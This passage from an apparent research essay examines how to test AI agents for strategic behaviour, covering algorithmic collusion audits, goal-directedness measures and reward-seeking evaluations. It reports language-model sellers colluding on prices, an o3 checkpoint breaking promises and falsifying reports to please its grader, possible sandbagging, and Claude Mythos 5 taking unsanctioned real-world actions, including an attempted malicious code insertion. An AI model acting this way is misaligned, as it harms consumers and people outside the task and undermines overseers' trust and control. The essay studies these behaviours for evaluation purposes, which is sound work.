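In the refined audit, the auditor chooses a regret limit r and a confidence level, such as 95%. With enough data, a seller whose regret under these assumptions is at most r at its true cost passes with at least 95% probability. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with at least 95% probability. The audit guarantees neither result for regret between r and 2r.

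"Enough data" can mean a great deal. If there are k price levels up to a maximum of p̄, and the seller uses each of its prices with probability at least π, the guarantee holds at 95% confidence once the number of rounds reaches

T = 2 × ln(2k²/0.05) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

To be sure of catching the seller in the table, r would have to be about 0.003. With ten price levels up to $1 and each price used at least 5% of the time, the formula gives about 81 billion rounds. That is enough, but probably far more than necessary. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers usually settled at 60 and 65 cents, and a million rounds were enough for a useful estimate. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor allowed a cost of 30 cents. With a cut-off of 0.006, the seller would fail at its true cost but pass at 30 cents.

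Testers who build their own market avoid both problems, because they know the costs and can calculate sales at every price. But the guarantee covers only errors in measuring regret. A seller that sets prices badly also has high regret, so it can fail the audit without colluding. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable in a rule for businesses, which can easily obtain a better algorithm. It would be a serious flaw in a capability threshold, because the weakest models might fail most often. The audit also judges a single run rather than the algorithm, so a seller that tossed a coin to decide whether to collude would pass if the coin came up against it.

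### Language models as sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms in each of 300 rounds. Each copy's prompt contained up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written earlier. The copies could communicate only through prices, and their prompts did not identify the rival as a computer program.

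The researchers instructed every model to maximise long-run profit, but ended the instructions in one of two ways. The first ending told the model to explore different strategies but not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran each version 21 times. With the second ending, prices averaged $1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The first ending led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. When asked, models given the first ending also answered that a lower price usually sells more, so missing information does not explain the difference.

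Fish and colleagues later changed the second prompt to say that earlier profits are better than later ones, which should make sellers less patient and so less willing to keep prices high. The average price hardly changed, at $1.685. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first ending, and prices averaged $1.79. If both sellers charged exactly that in every round, either could cut its price to $1.61 and earn about 11% more for one round, so both would have high calibrated regret.

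The evidence that these models punish price cuts is weaker than the evidence about their prices. In the GPT-4 experiments, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, a model with the first ending charged about 1 cent less in the next round, and a model with the second about 0.2 cents less. The Q-learning programs, by contrast, lowered their prices by 24 cents whether the rival's cut was large or small. Even at the higher of the two GPT-4 rates, a one-round cut from $1.78 to $1.61 would be profitable, because the seller would gain about 10% of a round's profit and then lose about 6% in total over the following rounds. However, these rates come from ordinary price movements, and a sudden deep cut might provoke a stronger response. Forcing one seller to make such a cut and measuring its rival's response would settle the question.

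Sellers could keep prices high because they fear punishment, even if no seller ever punishes another. To test this, Fish and colleagues reset earlier runs and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about the same amount. The replacement also erased the model's other notes, but that can't fully explain the results, because the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

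An overseer who searched the models' plans for concerns about a price war would rarely have found any, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences mentioned one. Asking a model directly may not help either. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, the answer was no.

Related experiments suggest that collusion can occur in more than one kind of market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which firms run by language models sold several products and chose quantities instead of prices. The firms divided the market by specialising, without communicating directly. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which models colluded by exchanging messages.

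For a threshold, the effect of prompt wording matters as much as the average price. A developer that tested only the second prompt ending could underestimate what its customers' agents would do with the first. It should therefore choose a range of ordinary prompts before testing and report the result for each, not just an average.

### High prices without punishment

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that is difficult for both definitions. Two sellers have no costs and charge at most $1, and the cheaper one gets the whole market, so the competitive price is close to zero. The first seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm, which over time does at least as well as the best single price would have done. The second draws its price from the same fixed distribution in every round, whatever the first seller does.

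Suppose the second seller picks a random price between 0 and $1. A price of p wins the market with probability 1 − p, so the learner's expected earnings are p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 50 cents. Once the learner has learned to charge 50 cents, it earns an average of 25 cents per round and the second seller earns 12.5 cents. Buyers pay an average of 37.5 cents, far above the competitive price.

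The second seller can do better with a different distribution. Suppose the probability that it charges more than p is 0.37/p, for any p from 37 cents to $1. If the learner charges 50 cents, it wins 74% of the time and earns 37 cents on average. If it charges 98 cents, it wins 38% of the time and again earns 37 cents. The learner gains nothing by charging less, and a tiny change to the distribution makes 98 cents its best price. The second seller then undercuts the learner in most rounds and also earns about 37 cents. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found by computer that buyers pay about 74 cents on average in such a market.

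Forcing either seller to cut its price would reveal no punishment here. The second seller does not react to the learner's price cuts. If the second seller cuts its price for one round, the learner barely changes its own price, because one round hardly affects its long record. The sellers are therefore not colluding under the definition used by Calvano and colleagues, although buyers pay almost three-quarters of the monopoly price.

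The two sellers get different results in the regret audit. The learner passes if its algorithm drives calibrated regret to zero. The second seller fails, because it could have earned 97 cents instead of 37 by charging 97 cents in every round. Hartline and colleagues make this point in reply, noting that prices could not stay above the competitive level if both sellers had no calibrated regret.

But the audit counts a profit as missed even if the seller could not have kept it. If the second seller always charged 97 cents, the learner would soon charge 96, and the extra profit would disappear. Given how the learner adapts, the fixed distribution is close to the best strategy, and neither seller can gain much by switching algorithms.

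| Case | Forced price cut | Calibrated-regret audit |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning sellers that settle at $1.78 | Finds punishment | Both fail |
| Learner against a fixed distribution | Finds no punishment | Learner passes, the other seller fails |
| Seller that overcharges through incompetence and ignores its rival | Finds no punishment | Fails |
| Colluding seller with a plausible higher cost | Finds any punishment, whatever the cost | Can pass |

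A tester could screen with the audit, since it catches more of these cases, and then use forced cuts to find out why a seller failed. Some of the cuts should last for many rounds. If the second seller in this example had to charge 97 cents permanently, the learner's response would show what keeps the second seller from choosing that price.

The example also bears on whether to test a model alone or as part of a group. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if both sellers use common types of no-regret algorithm, prices fall to the competitive level. A developer that tested such an algorithm only against a copy of itself would therefore find nothing wrong, even though it supports high prices when its rival uses a fixed distribution of prices. The regret audit partly avoids this problem because each seller can pass it whatever the others do. But it guarantees competitive prices only if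 every seller passes, and a developer controls only its own model.

### Teams that fail without strategy

A group of AI agents can produce a bad outcome without acting strategically. *Aligning AI Teams* studied cooperative teams in which developers had trained each agent to behave safely. On software and consulting tasks, the teams could act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

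An agent can leave a safety check to a colleague without predicting what the colleague wants or will do. Psychologists have studied the same tendency in bystanders to emergencies since the 1960s. Letting the agents criticise each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. Appointing one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

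Agents can also interfere with each other because they serve different people. *Worse Together* (2026), by Paliskara and colleagues, compared a single agent that served all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In four simulated settings with shared resources, separate agents led to worse outcomes for the group.

In one scenario, four colleagues order dinner together on a budget of $92. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has asked the team not to use the shared budget for a gluten-free item for him, because two plain side dishes are enough. An order that respects his wishes costs $91.90. An assistant that adds one small item for its own user would break the budget, even if it meant no harm and hadn't considered the other assistants.

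A threshold based only on group outcomes would flag both kinds of team, although neither result is evidence of strategic ability. Testers can check for simpler causes by changing how the team works. If appointing a safety lead removes the problem, diffused responsibility is the likely cause. If one agent serving all the users does much better than separate agents, divided loyalties or poor coordination probably caused the problem. Neither check fully rules out strategy, since a strategic agent might also behave better once somebody is clearly responsible for watching it.

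It therefore makes sense to apply a threshold for strategic behaviour to the model but include groups in the test. The developer could specify the groups in advance, such as copies of the model, older models, and simple programs with fixed rules. These should include two copies that maximise their joint payoff, which is the hard case for the formal definition. The model would cross the threshold if it reached the level in any of these groups. Failures of responsibility or coordination need a different response, such as requiring every team of agents to have a safety lead before deployment.

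## Agents with several objectives

All the tests described so far assume that a single number can express how good an outcome is for each player, but most AI agents have several aims. A coding agent should write code that works, finish quickly and leave its user's other files alone, and training may have given it further aims that nobody wrote down. If such an agent changes its behaviour when a rival's situation changes, it may have predicted the rival's next move, or it may have begun to weigh its own aims differently.

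### Payoff vectors and weights

When an agent has several objectives, each outcome has a payoff vector, a list with one number per objective. The agent can compare vectors using scalarisation, which turns each vector into a single number. The simplest method multiplies each number in the vector by a weight for that objective and adds up the results.

Suppose the agent that runs the small coffee stall puts weight w on profit and 1 − w on customer ratings.

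| Option | Profit | Ratings | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (market) | 10 | 2 | 2 + 8w |
| B (station) | 7 | 6 | 6 + w |
| C (park) | 3 | 8 | 8 − 5w |

An agent that weights its objectives, with weight w on profit, prefers B to A if w is below 4/7 and B to C if w is above 1/3. If we assume that an agent uses weights, its choice of B therefore shows only that w is between 1/3 and 4/7. An agent that judges each option by its worse score would also choose B, because B's worse score is 6 and the other options' are 2 and 3. If B scored (6, 4) instead, this second agent would still choose it, but no agent using weights would, because w would have to be both below 1/3 and above 4/7.

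Suppose the agent switches from B to A. Its weight on profit may have risen above 4/7. Alternatively, the weight may have stayed at 1/2, which puts B ahead by 6.5 to 6, but the agent may have changed its forecast of what the large stall will do. If the large stall's arrival at the station would cut the small stall's profit there from 7 to 2, A becomes the better choice once the agent thinks this is more than 20% likely. The switch looks the same in both cases, but only the second involves predicting what the large stall will do.

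### Extending the formal test

Testers can apply Wright and Leyton-Brown's definition to an agent with several objectives by comparing two games that differ only in the other agents' payoffs, with the agent's own payoffs on every objective unchanged in every outcome. The agent then has the same reasons to prefer one outcome to another in both games, whatever weights it gives its objectives, so testers don't need to know the weights. If it reliably behaves differently in the two games, it is other-responsive. The weights must not drift between games, however, so testers should use fresh conversations and run the games in random order.

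When an agent has several objectives, one action dominates another if it scores higher on every objective whatever the other players do. Any agent that wants more of everything will then prefer it. Fewer pairs of games qualify than with a single objective, because an action that is better on one objective is often worse on another.

The paired-games test needs similar care. In this version, each cell shows Row's payoffs on two objectives.

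| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | (4, 9) | (0, 1) |
| Row plays D | (2, 5) | (3, 6) |

Row does better on both objectives by playing U if Column plays L, and by playing D if Column plays R. A Row player that predicts Column's move should therefore switch between U and D when the tester changes which action is dominant for Column. If the second objective favoured U against both of Column's moves, an agent that cared mainly about that objective would always play U, however well it predicted Column, so its failure to switch would be weak evidence about its ability.

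The theorem about elementary rules does not carry over unchanged to agents with several objectives. Suppose an agent discards every action whose average rating is below 5, then picks the remaining action with the highest average profit. It needs two numbers for each outcome, so it is not elementary in the original sense, yet it ignores everyone else's payoffs. Testers should therefore check for other-responsiveness directly.

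### When an agent cares about others

The extended test fails if one of the agent's objectives is the welfare of others. A tester cannot change Column's payoffs while holding Row's vector fixed, because Column's payoffs are part of that vector. Row may switch because it cares about Column, without predicting what Column will do. Developers train many models to be helpful, so this case may be common.

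In the original pair of games, Column gets 2 points for its dominant action and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the joint-payoff rule switches from U to D, as a best-responder does.

Testers could separate predicting Column's choice from caring about Column's payoff by lowering Column's reward from 2 points to 0.02. If Row knows that Column is a program that always maximises its own payoff, Column is as predictable as before, but Row has almost no reason to act for Column's benefit. U and L now give the highest joint payoff in both games (4.02 in Game 1 and 4 in Game 2, with 4 points going to Row each time), so an agent following the joint-payoff rule would no longer switch. An agent that cares without predicting would switch only if it valued Column's points more than 50 times as much as its own.

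Another control removes Column's choice. Row chooses either 5 points for itself and none for Column, or 4 points for itself and c points for Column. The tester raises c from 0 to 6. Row has no move by Column to predict, so if its choice changes as c rises, it must be responding directly to Column's welfare.

| Row's decision rule | Switches when Column's reward is 2 | Switches when it is 0.02 | Responds when Column has no choice |
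|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores Column | No | No | No |
| Predicts Column and maximises its own payoff | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aims for the highest joint payoff without predicting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Predicts Column and maximises the joint payoff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three tests together distinguish all four rules, including the last, which predicts its opponent but counts as nonstrategic under the 2020 definition.

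A more detailed version of the no-choice control already exists. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between itself and another person 25 times, at varying exchange rates. A tester can use such choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to the other person's payoff.

### The order of averaging and scalarising

When outcomes are uncertain, an agent can either scalarise each outcome's vector of scores and then average the results, or average the vectors and then scalarise. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a commuter who multiplies a score for speed by a score for comfort. If the scores are (0, 2) one day and (2, 0) the next, each day's product is 0, so the average is 0. But the average vector is (1, 1), and its product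 is 1. Scalarising first makes sense if every journey matters separately, and averaging first if the commuter cares about the long run.

The order of scalarising and averaging makes no difference if the agent uses a weighted sum. For other kinds of scalarisation, it can determine whether a game has an equilibrium, as Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020) show in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*. If every player scalarises first, a finite game becomes an ordinary one with a single payoff per player, so it always has at least one Nash equilibrium. If the players average first, it may have none.

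Their example has two players who always receive the same payoff vector.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: middle | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: left | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Player 1: middle | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Player 1: right | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Player 1 adds the squares of the two numbers and prefers unbalanced outcomes, since (4, 0) is worth 16 and (2, 2) only 8. Player 2 multiplies the numbers and prefers balance, since (4, 0) is worth 0 and (2, 2) is worth 4. Suppose both players average the outcomes before doing these calculations. Player 1 can then gain by always playing left or always playing right whenever the average is (2, 2), and player 2 can gain by restoring the balance whenever the average is unbalanced. At least one player always wants to change, so the game has no equilibrium, and an agent's distance from equilibrium is undefined.

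If both players scalarise before averaging, there is an equilibrium in which player 2 always plays middle and player 1 plays left or right with equal probability. Player 1 then gets 10, the most it can get against middle. But if player 1 averages first, the same behaviour gives it an average of (2, 2), which is worth 8, while always playing left would give it 10. The order of calculation alone therefore changes its best-response gap from 0 to 2. The gap is still defined in both cases, so it is a safer measure than distance from equilibrium for agents with several objectives.

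Ropke and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists when all players average their payoffs before applying their utility functions, and those functions are continuous and quasiconcave, which roughly means that players prefer balanced outcomes to extreme ones. A tester still has to know whether the agents average first or apply their utility functions first, because the two orders can lead to entirely different equilibria.

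The order of averaging and combining scores also affects how a tester should interpret behaviour that looks random. In another of their examples, an athlete shares a small gym with a neighbour who always runs. The athlete scores (4, 1) for fitness and strength by running and (1, 4) by lifting weights, and multiplies the two scores. Either workout alone is worth 4, but alternating gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), worth 6.25. A tester who scored each workout separately would see no benefit in alternating and might mistake it for noise. Testers can avoid this problem by telling the model how to combine the objectives and whether each game counts separately.

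### Separating aims from ability

An agent's behaviour depends on both what it wants and how well it pursues what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They represent an agent by a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour.

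A stall agent that always goes to the station may have a reward function that favours what the station offers, and plan well. It may instead have the opposite reward function and plan so badly that it always chooses the option with the lowest reward. Or it may have no objective, and a planner that outputs "station" whatever the reward function. Watching the agent in more situations does not show which explanation is right, because explanations of all three kinds can fit everything it does.

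Scientists often deal with this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because absurd explanations like the last one are among the simplest. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost no complexity, so an agent's true aims and their opposite are about equally simple. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation, so their argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what that means.

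A model that fails the paired-games test may simply be aiming for a low score. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same problem in inferring human preferences. To rule this explanation out, the tester needs what they call a normative assumption, which is an assumption about the agent's aims or rationality that does not come from observing the agent.

People make assumptions about each other's objectives all the time, and often agree on who is being irrational. A tester makes one by telling a model to maximise its points and assuming that it tries. This is often reasonable, but the developer should state the assumption alongside the threshold, since a low score means little without it.

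### Consistent choices

Economists can at least test whether some stable set of aims would explain an agent's choices. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on meat and tomatoes. When meat costs $1 a unit and tomatoes $2, it buys 2 units of meat and 4 of tomatoes. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 of meat and 2 of tomatoes. Each time, it could have bought the other combination for only $8. Its first choice implies that it prefers the first combination, and its second implies the opposite.

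The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that arise from a chain of several choices. By Afriat's theorem (explained in *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews 2026), a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function would lead an agent to make all of them. Afriat's index measures how close the choices come to satisfying GARP. It is the largest fraction by which a tester can multiply every budget in the comparisons without leaving a contradiction. In the example, the contradiction disappears when the budgets shrink from $10 to $8, so the index is 0.8. Consistent choices score 1. Some inconsistent choices that involve exact ties can also score 1, but random prices make such ties very unlikely.

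The two goods can also be two objectives, such as points for the agent and points for somebody else. If the index is high, a single trade-off between the objectives can explain nearly all the choices. The tester then has less reason to attribute a later switch to unstable weights.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 this test, with 25 budget choices in each of four areas (risk, time, food, and sharing with another person), and repeated it 100 times. The model's average index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people who did the same tasks. But its consistency fell significantly when the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and when it had to pick from 11 fixed options. Andrews points out that the tasks used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and cites a later study in which assigning models a role, such as "economist", made them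 much less consistent.

More recent results are also mixed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) made models answer with a single token, before any written reasoning. It found that they behaved like textbook rational agents in several respects, but its preference estimates differed almost fourfold between model families. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested the axioms behind expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk. According to Andrews, violations were widespread but much less common in models that did more reasoning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results in this field depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices. A model may therefore weigh its objectives consistently under one prompt but differently under another, so the wording should stay the same throughout a paired test.

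Consistency is not evidence of strategic behaviour. A program that spends its whole budget on meat scores a perfect 1 without taking other agents into account, while a strategic agent may look inconsistent if its expectations of a rival change between choices. A high index also doesn't reveal the agent's goals, since many utility functions can fit the same choices. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible aims.

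### Measuring goal-directedness

Another approach measures how well a supposed goal predicts an agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a mouse that can go left or right and smells cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, someone who assumes it moves at random gives each move a probability of 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.69. Someone who assumes it seeks cheese imperfectly can give the cheese side a probability of 0.8, for an average logarithm of −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

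MacDermott and colleagues allow for different levels of skill by considering every average payoff the agent could achieve. For each payoff, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, then use whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the agent does. If the goal is unknown, they search a set of possible goals for the one with the highest score.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. It may dislike cheese, or it may want cheese but always act in the worst way to get it, an ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The score also depends on which goals the tester considers, and it may be misleadingly low if the tester overlooks the real one. An agent that never randomises is perfectly directed towards doing exactly what it does, so measuring a language model against its own text reveals very little.

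Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure breaks down when there is a second agent. Suppose, in their example, that two mice compete for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether this is a bluff or a poor sense of smell. What counts as good behaviour for each mouse depends on how the other reasons, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. A measure that ignored the second mouse could give a clever bluff a low score, although a test for strategic behaviour should detect such bluffs.

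They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That seems too strong for a controlled test, because a tester can replace the second mouse with a program that follows a known rule. The program is then part of the environment, and the measure works again for that opponent. But their other objection, that a goal can be more or less specific, still applies. A player who wants to win a tennis match and one who wants to win it by a wide margin may play the same way for most of the match.

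Ability is a further complication, since an agent may want something and be unable to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by testing each skill separately and calculating how well a model would do if it used all of them:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

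In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choices give an average of 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. Its score is then 2/3, because it gained 2 cm of the possible 3 cm over random choice.

Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of a score of 1 on at least some tasks. All eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements per block, then continued to take one. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. These models are now old, and the researchers excluded reasoning models because those models often invented the environment's responses.

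A model that does worse in a larger task than its results in separate tests predict may be deliberately underperforming. But a model that also underperformed in the separate tests would go undetected. If it took poor measurements in those tests, lowering its predicted result from 18 cm to 17 cm, its score would rise from 2/3 to 1. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, not any other goal the model might have.

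Examining a model's internals can provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. It may only have associated keys with progress, but an observer might conclude that getting the key was one of its goals.

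The researchers trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity, to recover where the model placed itself and the goal. The maps were rough, but the model's moves broadly fitted them. Such a map can help distinguish a mistake from a different aim. If a model moves away from the goal and its internal map has the goal in the wrong place, it is probably mistaken.

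These mazes contained no other agents, so the results are not direct evidence about strategic behaviour. Researchers could adapt the method to the paired-games test by training a probe to read Column's next move from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeded while the model kept choosing the wrong action, it would be less likely that the model was failing because it could not predict Column. But the probe might itself be working out Column's move from the payoffs in the prompt, so the researchers would also need to show that altering this internal information changes what the model does.

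## Behavioural tests that change one incentive or belief at a time

Outside games, testers rarely have a table of payoffs, but they can run a counterfactual test, in which they change one fact about a situation and see whether the model acts differently. Suppose an agent leaves an error out of a report to its manager. It may have overlooked the error, or it may have omitted it because the manager punishes errors. If it reports the same error to a manager who doesn't punish them, the second explanation becomes more likely.

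Under the behavioural criterion, conduct is strategic if it depends, in the right direction, on what it would achieve. The conduct should be more common when it would work than when it wouldn't:

effect = rate of the conduct when it would work − rate when it would not

If the agent omits the error in 60% of reports to the strict manager and 20% of reports to the relaxed one, the effect is 40 percentage points. Since almost any edit to a prompt can shift a model's output, testers should also run a version with an irrelevant change, such as a different name for the manager. If that change alone moves the rate by 15 points, the wording could explain a good part of the 40-point difference.

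The criterion also applies to continuous actions if the tester compares average amounts instead of rates. When there are several other agents, the tester can change one agent's goals or what it can observe and leave the others unchanged.

### What an action was for

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this idea exactly. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action also guaranteed to cause the outcome. Someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

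The coffee stalls illustrate the definition. When the large stall is at the market, the small stall's agent does best at the station, where it earns 3 (in hundreds of dollars). Suppose it instead posts a false notice that the market is closed. The large stall goes to the station, so the small stall has the market to itself and earns 6, minus 1 for the customers it annoys. A bakery van also stays away, but this doesn't affect the agent's profit.

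| | Profit with the false notice | Best profit without it |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 5 | 3 |
| The large stall is certain to go to the station | 5 | 6 |
| The bakery van is certain to stay away | 5 | 3 |

If the large stall were certain to go to the station anyway, the agent would have no reason to post the notice, so it intended to move the large stall. It would still post the notice if the van were certain to stay away, so the van's absence was a side effect.

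The definition also covers instrumental goals, which are intermediate steps towards another goal. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that has to fetch coffee resists being switched off. If the robot were certain to stay on, it would not need to resist, so under the definition it intended to stay on.

Changing one fact at a time can miss an intention when an agent has several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax. Suppose each benefit is worth $20 to her and the donation costs $30, so she gains $30 by donating. If she were sure of one benefit without donating, she would still donate, because keeping her money would be worth $20. If she were sure of two, keeping her money would be worth $40, and she would stop. A tester who guaranteed the benefits one at a time would wrongly conclude that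 none of them was a reason. The full definition therefore allows for sets of outcomes, as long as no smaller set would be enough to change the decision. Tests of an agent with several objectives likewise need to guarantee outcomes in combination.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In another example, a man sets out to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Changing the situation in a test is therefore useless unless the model detects the change.

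Ward and colleagues also give a definition that uses only behaviour. It agrees with the belief-based one if the agent still finds the best action after each change and adapts only when it gains by doing so. Real models often don't meet these conditions. A model that misses a change, or reasons badly about it, will appear to have no intention.

Intention is broader than strategic behaviour, since an agent can intend to water plants without involving any other agent. For a capability threshold, the intended outcome should therefore be something another party does or fails to do. These tests also measure propensity. To measure capability, testers can give the model a goal that rewards adapting and see how well it adapts. Google DeepMind has published evaluations of stealth and situational awareness, the two abilities named in Google's tracked level.

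### Opposite beliefs about the grader

During reinforcement learning, a grader (usually an automated program) scores a model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or to do whatever the grader rewards, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes these two cases by changing what a model believes about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on those beliefs.

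The researchers trained the model further on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that presented the grader's preference as an established fact. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might not believe it, or might recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers want. They used about 4,600 documents for each description of an authority's preference. The documents described what the authority rewards but never showed an AI model acting on it, because the model being tested might have copied the example.

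Changing only a model's belief about the grader did not show whether the model was trying to please the grader or users. A model that learns the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. In early trials, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on mirrored sets of documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. With this design, a shift towards the grader's style cannot be explained as an attempt to please users.

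The measure compares how often the two copies use style f:

gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − logit R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f)

R is the rate at which a copy uses f. The logit of a rate p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used odds because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them.

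They applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The features were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against an invented European law. The later checkpoints had therefore not just become more responsive to any authority they read about.

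The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the opposite. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and keeping the promise got in the way of finishing.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
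|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by about 68, and the early checkpoint's by about two. Each rate came from roughly 300 samples, so chance cannot explain the difference between the checkpoints. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

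The late checkpoint also shows why both copies are necessary. It already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents. A tester who had only taught it that the grader rewards finishing would have seen almost no change, and might have concluded that its behaviour did not depend on what the grader rewards.

This is one of the few behavioural tests that have been checked against a known answer. The researchers trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. They compared each version's target with the three other authorities on four sets of tasks. The versions favoured their targets in 33 of 36 comparisons. The three failures all involved the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. That version had learned its role least well, and the original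 model already favoured the grader.

A harder check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists in short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood separately had the impression that the training had affected Kimi less.

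A null result is much harder to interpret, because if a new model shows no gap, it may be indifferent to the grader or the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task. The tasks were also mostly short, and the extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs.

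The method doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. Based on Ward and colleagues' definition, the tester could tell them apart by guaranteeing the suspected further aim, for example by convincing the model that nobody will retrain it whatever score it gets. A model that sought approval only to avoid retraining should then stop following the grader.

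### Replaying an incident with the facts changed

The second design starts from a real incident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

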